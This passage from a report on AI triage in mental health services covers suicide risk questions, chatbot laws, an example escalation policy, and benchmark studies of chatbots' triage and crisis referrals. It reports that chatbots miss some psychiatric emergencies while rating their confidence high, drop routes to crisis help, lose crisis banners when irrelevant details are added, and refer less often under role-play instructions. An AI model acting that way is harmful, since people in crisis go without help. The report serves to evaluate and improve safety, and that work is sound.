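The total score also hides the answer that matters most for judging danger. Each PHQ-9 question scores from 0 to 3, and the ninth asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Someone can score 24 with no such thoughts, while someone who has them nearly every day and reports no other symptoms scores 3. A system that uses only the total would escalate the wrong person. The ninth answer needs its own rule, and so do the direct questions about psychosis and trauma.

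Severity still has some use. The English manual's two rules for more severe depression lead to different decisions for this woman, so a commissioner has to choose one and record the choice. The choice may depend on what the low-intensity tier consists of. The FDA's advisers were more comfortable with an AI therapy device for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. The pooled analysis in which severely ill people did well with low-intensity treatment predates generative AI, so it does not resolve the advisers' concern. The woman could reasonably start self-help with a practitioner who speaks to her every week. If the tier were an unmonitored AI programme, a clinician should assess her first.

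### Predicting suicide and assessing present need

The evidence on existing suicide prediction scales is discouraging for designers who hope to replace the rules about danger with a predictive model. *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*, from the University of Manchester's national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients, summarises several studies, including one published in 2017 that followed people at several centres after they had harmed themselves. Most of the scales tested in that study did no better than a clinician's or the patient's own rating of the risk, and some did considerably worse.

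The 2022 NICE guideline on self-harm therefore advises against using such scales, or sorting people into low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who is ready for discharge. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the guideline says assessment should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. NHS England tells Talking Therapies services, including those that already use AI referral assistants, to follow the guideline.

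Supporters of the advice often rely on two figures that need careful reading. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) cites a positive predictive value below 5%, meaning that fewer than 5 in 100 people flagged by a tool go on to die by suicide. The letter concludes that the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time, but that error rate applies only to the people they flag. The predictive value is low largely because suicide is rare. Even a 4% chance of dying would justify a great deal of care, so the low value is not a reason to withhold help from the people flagged.

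The other figure concerns the people a rating would leave out. A document on risk assessment from the University of Nottingham cites the national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients. Of the patients who died by suicide between 2009 and 2019, 46% had been in contact with services in the week before, and services had classed 80% of these as low risk. The ratings may still have been informative. If staff had rated 95% of all their patients as low risk, the remaining 5% would have died by suicide at nearly five times the rate of the low-risk group. But a service that gave urgent help only to people with a higher rating would have missed four in five of those who died within a week of contact.

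Some researchers have found shortcomings in NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), on which the advice rests, and want future versions to take account of better evidence. A more accurate model could change the balance, but intent would still change quickly. NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, a summary of newer NHS England guidance, points to evidence that people may have no planned intent only minutes before they act, so an estimate made at referral can be out of date the same day.

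When a person types that they want to die, a triage system has to respond somehow, even if it only carries on with the questionnaire. NICE's advice concerns predictions, so the software can still act on the person's present state. It can ask "Have you taken anything today?", and a clinician who rings ten minutes later can check the answer. Nobody can check at the time whether the person will die by suicide within a year, and testing a system on that prediction would take years and a very large number of people. The guideline doesn't rule out algorithms like the one in the main trial, because they forecast recovery with guided self-help, not suicide.

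NHS England's manual suggests how software should treat answers to risk questions. A worrying answer deserves a serious response, but a reassuring one does not rule out future risk. Software should therefore bring in a human sooner after a "yes" and change nothing after a "no", so that the person keeps the same booked assessment and the same chance to speak up later. The triage report should also give the clinician the person's own answers without a "low risk" label, because a busy reader who sees that label might not ask about risk again.

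This works in a service where a clinician eventually speaks to everyone. An app with no clinician has no later assessment, so answering "no" to a question about suicide in effect clears the person, even if the designer didn't intend that. The only safeguards left are to repeat the questions, watch for danger in every conversation, and have a human who can take over when the answer changes.

### What legislators and regulators require

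Lawmakers in California and New York have concentrated on present danger, and they require less than a clinical service would. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many notices they issued. A user who suffers harm because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The yearly count will not show how many suicidal users the chatbot missed, or how many of those who saw a notice reached anyone.

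New York law prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring the user to crisis services, such as the national 988 line (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The enacted bill, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, counts self-injury as self-harm even when the person does not intend to die. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

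Neither state requires a human to contact the user, and neither law addresses PTSD, a poor outlook or a request to speak to a person. A chatbot that collects one set of referral answers is probably not covered by either law, because it does not maintain a relationship with the user, but an AI programme that talks to someone every day for six weeks could well be.

California has since gone further for under-18s with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that decides there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line. An operator can therefore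 meet this duty without telling a parent, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. The operator must try to tell a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

These duties begin on 1 July 2027. From then, operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health problems, unless it is built for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A company that wanted to offer teenagers in California a low-intensity tier of AI care would probably need to go through the FDA.

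Another California bill, AB 1988, proposed adding a human moderator. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the April 2026 version. After one credible expression of intent to harm oneself or others, the chatbot would warn the user and show the 988 contact details. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop responding until a human moderator had read the conversation and decided what to do. The bill relies on context, not keywords alone, and forbids the chatbot from assessing a user's level of risk, which fits NICE's advice. But the moderator only has to be an employee or agent of the operator and needs no clinical training. Stopping the chat also cuts the person off before anyone has arrived to take over. A clinical service should keep the conversation open until a clinician joins.

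On 6 November 2025 the FDA's advisers discussed what should happen when a clinician prescribes an AI therapy device. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health. FDA staff named missed and delayed detection of a crisis among the hazards. The advisers wanted the clinician to evaluate each patient fully before prescribing and to agree with the patient in advance what to do if symptoms got worse. They suggested a one-tap button to call for extra help, including emergency services, and wanted trials to count false negatives, the cases that a device fails to flag. This advice does not bind the FDA or any company.

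Chase Chick, whose company sells an app backed by licensed counsellors, also told the meeting that anyone overseeing AI health support should be a licensed clinician. An adviser asked how to stop companies from meeting such a rule with too few staff, and Chick replied that regulators would have to require enough clinicians for the number of users. Chick has a commercial interest in this answer, but the adviser's question applies to every escalation rule, because an alert doesn't help if the only clinician on duty is already on another call.

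### An example of an escalation policy

The policy below is for a hypothetical adult service in England. The service's AI triage system takes referrals, a clinician then assesses everyone, and the low-intensity tier is guided self-help with a practitioner. Published rules set few response times, but Patient Safety Learning's *Self-harm* (2022) reports that NICE requires a GP who assesses someone after self-harm to provide aftercare within 48 hours. The policy uses the same 48-hour limit for its follow-up calls, and its other times are illustrative.

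**Escalation at first contact**

1. The clinical lead owns this policy. It applies to everyone who starts a referral, including people who stop before the end.
2. The system checks every message for danger. If several rules apply to one person, staff follow the fastest.
3. *Danger now.* If someone reports an overdose, a serious injury, a plan or intent to kill themselves, a threat to another person, or that they cannot stay safe, the system alerts the duty clinician, who joins the conversation within five minutes and calls 999 if necessary. The system shows emergency numbers at once and keeps the conversation open. If the duty clinician does not respond in time, the system alerts the backup clinician.
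4. *Thoughts of suicide or self-harm without a plan or intent.* A clinician rings the same day, agrees a safety plan, and rings again within 48 hours.
5. *Possible psychosis or mania.* A senior clinician rings within one working day and arranges specialist care if the person needs it.
6. *Possible PTSD or social anxiety disorder.* An assessor checks the diagnosis within two weeks and, if it is right, books high-intensity treatment.
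7. *Poor expected outcome.* If the forecast falls below the level set by the clinical lead, or a previous course of low-intensity treatment did not help, the system recommends high-intensity treatment. The assessor and the patient decide, and the assessor records the reason for any different choice.
8. *Request for a person.* Every screen has a "talk to a person" button. A practitioner rings by the end of the next working day. Nobody has to give a reason or finish the questionnaire first.
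9. A high PHQ-9 total does not by itself send anyone to high-intensity treatment. If the total is 20 or more, an assessor rings within five working days to check rules 3 to 7 before self-help begins.
10. The system must not describe anyone as low risk, close a referral, or cancel or shorten an assessment because of a reassuring answer.
11. If the rota has no duty clinician and backup, the service manager closes the system to new referrals and replaces it with a page of crisis contacts and a number for leaving a message.
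12. The system records which rule applied, when it alerted staff, and when a human first spoke to the person. The clinical lead reviews every late response each week.

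## How often AI triage misses emergencies or over-refers

An escalation policy works only if the software detects when someone meets one of its criteria. In 2026 several research groups tested this, mostly by giving chatbots written cases and comparing the answers with clinicians' judgements. When a message contained all the relevant facts, chatbots identified about 19 in 20 psychiatric emergencies and overstated the urgency of about 60% of the other cases. But people in trouble seldom supply all the facts, and there is much less evidence from working services.

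### Fifteen chatbots and 112 written cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of psychiatric triage. Two psychiatrists chose 28 pairings of a condition with a risk, such as depression with danger to dependent children. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote one short case at each of four levels of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the cases as messages from the patient or a relative. Fifteen chatbots from eight companies read the messages and chose an urgency level for each, without asking any questions.

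| Correct level | Chatbots chose it | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or an appointment already booked | 46.2% | 53.8% | Not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Emergency care now | 94.5% | Not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), and in all 23 they advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The interval is wide because the misses came from a small number of vignettes and chatbots. Of the 786 wrong answers across all urgency levels, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent, and 95% were off by one level. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed assessment within a week. Four chatbots got none of these cases right, while random guessing would have got 25% right.

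Seven chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed none of the 28 emergencies. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick together made 14 of the 23 errors. Because the test included only 28 emergencies, a chatbot that missed none could still have a true miss rate as high as 12%. Developers have released newer models since the test, but newer versions were not reliably safer within the four model families that the researchers compared.

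The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Llama 4 Maverick missed six emergencies but correctly placed 26 of the 28 cases that needed assessment within 48 hours. GPT-5.4 missed none but told 21 of those 28 people to seek emergency care. Most of the difference comes from the thresholds each chatbot uses to assign urgency levels, because all of them ranked the cases from least to most urgent fairly well. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as treating one urgency level as the level below, and applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. They did not test the corrections on new cases.

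Over-triage would matter more in a real service, where emergencies are rare. Suppose 1,000 people make contact, of whom 10 need emergency care and 40 need an assessment within two days. At the average rates in this test, software would send 9 of the 10 and 19 of the 40 to an emergency department. About two-thirds of those 28 people would not need emergency care, even if the software sent none of the other 950.

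### What the missed emergencies had in common

Seventeen of the 23 misses came from vignettes about a sharp decline in someone's mental state, and none came from vignettes in which suicide was the main risk. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed a person with panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days, had become disorganised from lack of sleep, and was not safe without supervision. Five missed a person with advanced dementia and delirium who was refusing food, drink and essential medication. Other missed cases included an architect in a manic episode who was selling everything they owned, and a single parent whose three young children had too little food and no safe supervision.

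In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot's written reasons described the collapse, the neglect or the continuing harm, but it still advised waiting a day or two, often because the person had no suicidal intent and was not violent. One of the other three misses concerned someone who had tried to force their way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife while hearing voices that gave them orders. In the last two, chatbots chose the 24-to-48-hour level for a confused elderly man found on a dual carriageway in freezing weather, but recommended immediate hospital care in the text. A service that routed people by the chosen level alone would leave him waiting, even though a relative who read the text would take him to hospital.

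A danger rule that looks mainly for suicide and violence would miss most of these people. The example policy also covers anyone who cannot stay safe, but the software may not identify them, because someone in this state may not describe themselves that way. It could ask whether the person has eaten, drunk and slept in the past two days, whether anyone is with them, and whether they are caring for a child or another dependant. A worrying answer to any of these should still count if the person says they have no thoughts of suicide.

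### Confident errors and divided clinicians

Passing only low-confidence answers to a human would have caught none of the 23 missed emergencies in the test, because the chatbots rated their confidence "high" on all of them. They gave the same rating to 95.6% of their answers overall. Asking the same chatbot again adds little, because its answers hardly vary. Taking the majority of three answers to each message raised the share of emergencies caught only from 94.3% to 94.9%. Disagreement between two different models is a more promising signal, since at least eight of the 15 chatbots got each missed case right.

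The correct answers are open to question. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, and two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level only 63.1% of the time. Agreement between a clinician and a chatbot was not much lower, at 58.2%. The clinicians were not a panel of specialists in psychiatric emergencies. The researchers knew the speciality of only 12, one of whom was a psychiatrist, and raters spent less than two minutes on each case on average.

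The clinicians tended to rate the vignettes as more urgent than the original labels indicated. On cases where at least 75% of the clinicians chose the same level, the chatbots' over-triage rate was 36.1% against the original labels and 23.1% against the clinicians' choices. The clinicians also classed more cases as emergencies, and the chatbots missed 35 of 430 of these, or 8.1%. Some of the apparent over-caution therefore reflects disagreement about the labels, and the miss rate is probably between 5% and 8% for cases written out in full.

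Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot health assistant, and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft also paid for the clinicians' ratings, but Copilot was not among the chatbots tested. The researchers plan to publish their data and code so that others can check the results.

### Why ChatGPT Health's 52% is not a general miss rate

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate, with ChatGPT Health under-triaging 51.6% of the emergencies in the test. The researchers tested this consumer health feature, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 vignettes that were mostly about physical illness. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms.

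The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage anyone in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. So the 52% describes how one product handled two illnesses in which the danger depends on how the patient's condition is developing. The psychiatric misses follow a similar pattern. Chatbots did well when an emergency had a well-known warning sign, and worse when they had to combine several signs of decline.

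The test's answer format also affected the result. ChatGPT Health had to choose a single letter and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency vignettes. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format, 21% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might but still asked for a single letter, and 50% when they let the models answer the reworded cases freely.

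Every miss in the free answers was advice to get care the same day, which the graders had to count as the 24-to-48-hour level. Same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is far better than waiting two days. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, OpenAI responded that the original test did not reflect how people normally use the product.

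Format mattered less in the psychiatric test. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recommended emergency care in 96.2% of emergencies. In physical medicine, some more recent models still miss serious cases. In its respiratory test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

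In one case from the ChatGPT Health test, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results. Blood tests have no bearing on whether he will take the pills. In all 32 versions, ChatGPT Health advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors who set the answers had accepted as reasonable.

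Ramaswamy and colleagues then expanded the test to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and only four triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. A service that relies on a separate crisis detector should therefore add reassuring but irrelevant details to a message that triggers an alert and check that the alert still fires.

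Reassurance from friends or family can also change the triage advice. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when they played the symptoms down, compared with 3.3% without such a comment. Just over half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, though nearly all stayed within the range the doctors accepted. This matters for psychiatric referrals because relatives often write on the patient's behalf.

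### Recognising a crisis without completing the referral

Someone in crisis also needs a route to a human, and a chatbot can recognise the crisis without providing one. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the data company Scale AI, scored 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set the criteria for a good reply, and a panel of three AI models judged the replies. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for getting the person help, such as naming a specific crisis service.

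Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 5.5% offered none. If that sample is typical, models gave no route in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised the crisis. The figure for missed steps is easy to misread as the share of people who got no referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a report for Time, carried a summary saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

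The final reply was often weaker than the conversation as a whole. In 18% of the 200 conversations, it gave no way to reach a human, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and did not repeat it. This would be about 6% of all recognised crises. Once a crisis contact appears, it should therefore stay on the screen for the rest of the conversation.

The strongest model missed a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%. Models responded barely better when the danger was greater, with an average score of 70.0% when the person was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when they were already doing so. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of all conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the person's distress was escalating but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A service should alert the duty clinician when a model returns an empty reply,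 because the person may urgently need help.

The scores need some caution because the criteria assume American crisis services, longer replies tend to score higher, and Rein and colleagues found only a weak link between a reply's score and clinicians' overall judgement of it. The count of conversations with no route to help is easier to interpret.

In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how readily models refer people with milder problems. They wrote 840 short statements covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity, starting with no symptom. Eight models replied to every statement. Six were small models that anyone can download, and two were cheaper commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not hold for the strongest chatbots.

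Every model referred people to a professional much more often once they mentioned any symptom. Greater severity had a smaller and less consistent effect, and some models responded almost the same way to mild and severe symptoms. The models also sometimes referred people who had reported nothing wrong. All eight suggested professional help in reply to "My energy levels have not changed much".

Benson and colleagues rightly do not treat more referrals as better. A severe form of one symptom, such as lying awake for hours, does not show that someone needs a therapist. The uneven response to severity is still a problem for triage. If a model refers nearly everyone who mentions a symptom, its referrals don't help the service decide whom to see first.

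The models also differed in where they sent people. When the statement implied suicidal thoughts, GPT-5 Mini always gave a helpline and rarely mentioned a mental health professional, while three other models usually did the reverse. The models mostly referred people with physical symptoms such as shaking to a doctor, and those with emotional symptoms to a therapist or a helpline. On average, the helpline appeared 66% of the way through the reply. Replies from Gemma 3 that included a helpline had 885 words before the first one, which is a lot to read for someone who can't concentrate.

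The models made far fewer referrals when the researchers told them to play a character. Most made fewer than half as many, and all eight made significantly fewer even for the most severe statements. A company that uses similar instructions to give its AI programme a name and a personality could reduce its referrals without knowing it. It should test the product with those instructions in place, since results for the underlying model may not apply to it.

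Role-play remains a weak point in newer and larger models. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI evaluation group, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models almost never encouraged suicide, and they connected people to human support more often than older ones did. But they still sometimes helped with creative writing when the details suggested the user was writing about their own death. The consumer apps showed crisis banners but were otherwise not generally safer than the same models without the app.

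Software made for mental health does not necessarily handle emergencies better than general software. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six general models with six specialised mental health models. The specialised models held reasonable conversations but had pronounced weaknesses in cases that involved risk. Commissioners should ask for test results on emergencies even for products designed solely for therapy.

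### Why complete vignettes make a system look better

The typical message in the psychiatric triage test was 564 words long. It had to include every clinical detail that might affect the urgency, and it ended by asking whether the person needed medical help and how soon. Few people in distress write like this. The 22-year-old student who hears voices might tell a chatbot only that his flatmates are keeping him awake. To find the psychosis, the software would have to ask whether he hears things that other people don't, and he would have to answer honestly, whereas a vignette already includes this information.

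An AI triage conversation can miss an emergency because the decisive fact never comes out or because the system misjudges it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system catches 94% of emergencies when it has all the facts, but the decisive fact comes out in only 70% of emergency conversations. If the system misses all the others, it catches 0.94 × 0.70, or about 66%, of emergencies. A vignette test would measure only the 94%, because it gives the system all the facts. The real loss could be smaller than in this example, because chatbots tend to over-triage and may escalate on partial information.

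In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

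The chatbots chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People who used the same chatbots chose the right level less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

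The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out relevant information, even though they had a written scenario to work from. In seven of the 16, the person added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

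The study covered physical illness, the participants were role-playing, and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but psychiatric patients may find it harder to give the facts than healthy volunteers reading from a page. Someone with mania may feel better than ever, and someone ashamed of self-harm may deliberately leave it out.

When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models playing the participants, the chatbots scored better than they had with people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted the human ones. This limits what anyone can conclude from tests with simulated patients, such as Transluce's, although Transluce used anonymised data from real ChatGPT and Claude users to make its simulations more realistic.

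Vignettes can also make a system look worse than it is, because in a real conversation it can ask follow-up questions. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected on the four emergency vignettes, 60% made the decision to seek emergency care depend on something they asked the person to check or report. A single-message test has to mark such an answer before the person can reply. Only a test with real users can measure whether asking helps, because that depends on what the person says next and whether the system changes its advice.

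### What studies of a deployed assistant can show

The best-known AI triage tool in routine use is the NHS referral chatbot Limbic Access. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* uses records of 64,862 people from one provider to compare patients who referred themselves through the chatbot with those who came by other routes. The researchers report that the tool made clinicians' assessments more efficient, shortened waits, reduced dropout, made treatment allocation more accurate and raised recovery rates.

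These are real patients in a working service, unlike the cases in a vignette test, but nobody assigned them at random to the chatbot or to another route. People who refer themselves by chatbot may be younger, more comfortable with technology or more determined to start treatment than people whose GP refers them. Any of these differences could raise recovery and lower dropout even if the chatbot had no effect. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences that a service records.

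NICE found company ties behind most of the evidence on referral assistants, which is another reason for caution. The findings may still be right, but the ties make an independent randomised comparison more valuable.

The researchers attribute much of the benefit to collecting clinical information before the assessment. This is plausible, because a clinician who already has the questionnaire scores and history can spend the call on what is unclear. If so, a well-designed online form might achieve some of the same gains. The study is therefore stronger evidence for gathering information early than for letting software judge how urgently someone needs care.

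More accurate allocation is the hardest of the five benefits to interpret. A service might measure it by counting how many patients later change their level of treatment. A fall in that number could mean that more patients started at the right level, but it could also mean that nobody acted when treatment failed. The services in the main trial moved few people up even after treatment had failed. Commissioners should look at how many people recovered without changing level, and how many left unwell without a second treatment.

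Claims about dropout also need to be checked for the type of product studied. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* reports that dropout was 23 percentage points lower among people who used an AI tool, but that tool supported patients during group therapy and did no triage. The study was also observational, so the people who used the tool may have been more likely to finish therapy anyway.

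The five benefits reported for Limbic Access do not include a count of missed severe cases. NHS services are unusually well placed to produce one, because a clinician assesses everyone after the chatbot has finished. A service could compare the chatbot's risk flags with the clinician's findings and count the people whose danger was found only at the assessment. The clinician would need to record a judgement before reading the chatbot's report, since a reassuring summary might influence that judgement. An app that sends most people straight to an AI programme has no such assessment, so its operator would have to arrange one for a random sample of the people the app did not escalate.

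## Setting the threshold at first contact

Fixed rules should cover emergencies, conditions such as PTSD, and people who ask for a human. Everyone else gets a score, and the service has to choose the score at which to escalate. Here, a "severe case" means anyone who needs a human expert, whatever their PHQ-9 score.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the software puts a person's chance of being a severe case at p. Count the harm of one unnecessary referral as 1 and the harm of one missed severe case as R, so that R = 10 means a miss is ten times as bad. Keeping the person at the low-intensity tier does harm only if they are a severe case, so the expected harm is p × R. Referring them does harm only if they are not, so the expected harm is 1 − p. The service should refer them when keeping them would do more harm:

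p × R > 1 − p

Adding p × 1 to both sides gives p × (1 + R) > 1, and therefore:

p > 1 / (1 + R)

If a miss is as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is 9 times as bad, to 5% if it is 19 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The argument comes from medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who in 1975 described a "therapeutic threshold", the chance of disease at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a person with the disease gains from treatment and H is what a person without the disease loses from it. B/H is the same ratio as R.

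When triage misses someone who should have been referred, that person loses only the benefit the referral would have brought. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking for people whose risk is 10% or more. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%.

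R therefore depends on what happens after the triage decision. If a clinician eventually assesses everyone, a miss delays someone's assessment by a few weeks, but R should be much higher for an app with no clinician follow-up. R is lower if a referral only puts someone in a six-month queue, though that is a better reason to shorten the queue than to raise the threshold.

### Ten thousand contacts a month

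A hypothetical service receives 10,000 first contacts a month, 500 of them severe cases, and can run its triage software at either of two thresholds.

| | Cautious threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 60% | 90% |
| Severe cases referred | 475 | 400 |
| Severe cases missed | 25 | 100 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 3,800 | 950 |
| All referrals | 4,275 | 1,350 |

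The cautious threshold finds 75 more severe cases and makes 2,850 more unnecessary referrals, or 38 for each extra severe case. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than 38 times the harm of an unnecessary referral. The formula gives a cut-off of 1/39, or about 2.6%, for R = 38.

The same figure comes from the people the two thresholds treat differently. The cautious threshold refers 2,925 people whom the strict one does not, and 75 of them (2.6%) are severe cases. That is an average, and people near the top of this band will be more likely to be severe cases than those near the bottom, so a threshold somewhere between the two may well work better than either.

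The answer also depends on how common severe cases are. If only 100 of the 10,000 were severe, as might happen in an app that anyone can download, moving to the cautious threshold would find 15 more of them and add 2,970 unnecessary referrals, or 198 for each extra severe case found instead of 38.

A service can gather more information before deciding whether to refer someone or keep them. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test, which gives two thresholds instead of one. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between. In triage, the test could be a short phone call from a practitioner.

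Suppose that a 15-minute call does a quarter as much harm as an unnecessary full assessment, picks out 90% of severe cases and wrongly passes on 10% of the others. If R is 38 and a person's chance of being a severe case is p, the expected harm is 38p for keeping them, 1 − p for referring them and 0.35 + 3.7p for calling them. A call is the best option when p is between about 1% and 14%. That range includes the single cut-off of 2.6%, so many people on either side of the cut-off should get a call.

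### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Developers often report accuracy, the share of people whom the software puts in the right group. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which is the same as setting R at 1.

Jamieson, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Care in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, show how much the choice of cut-off can matter. They built a model for a Canadian hospital from the records of 953 CBT patients. They classed 238 of these patients as complex because neither their depression nor their anxiety had improved enough by the end of treatment. They then tried two cut-offs for predicting which patients would be complex. One classified 69.0% of patients correctly and found 100 of the complex cases, with 157 false alarms. The other classified 74.9% correctly but found only 25 complex cases, with 26 false alarms.

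The more accurate cut-off missed nine in ten complex patients. It classified 714 of the 953 patients correctly, one fewer than if it had called nobody complex. The looser cut-off found 75 more complex patients and raised 131 more false alarms, fewer than two for each extra patient found. It is therefore the better choice if a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm.

The hospital's clinicians made their own decisions at intake, and had sent 97 of the 238 complex cases straight to one-to-one therapy, along with 250 other people. The looser cut-off matched their sensitivity with far fewer false alarms. That comparison favours the model, because half of the patients in it were also in the model's training data. The clinicians may also have been choosing people they expected to do well in one-to-one therapy, rather than trying to identify complex cases.

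### Comparing thresholds without agreeing on R

People who run a service may never agree on R. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), lets them compare options across a range of values of R. For each value, it divides an option's unnecessary referrals by R to convert them into an equivalent number of missed cases. It then subtracts that number from the severe cases found to get the option's net benefit.

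In the example, the strict threshold finds 400 severe cases with 950 unnecessary referrals. At R = 19, its net benefit is 400 − 950/19 = 350, which is as good as finding 350 severe cases with no unnecessary referrals. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 contacts and includes the option of referring everyone. Referring nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

| R | Matching cut-off | Cautious threshold | Strict threshold | Refer everyone |
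|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 53 | 294 | −556 |
| 19 | 5% | 275 | 350 | 0 |
| 38 | 2.6% | 375 | 375 | 250 |
| 99 | 1% | 437 | 390 | 404 |

A decision curve plots these figures against the cut-off. Vickers and colleagues advise choosing the option that does best across the range of reasonable preferences. Here the strict threshold is best for R between about 2.4 and 38, and the cautious one from 38 to 228. Above 228 the service should stop using the score and send everyone to a clinician. A clinical lead who thinks R is 10 and a commissioner who thinks it is 25 can therefore both accept the strict threshold without settling their difference. They would need to settle it only if one of them put R above 38.

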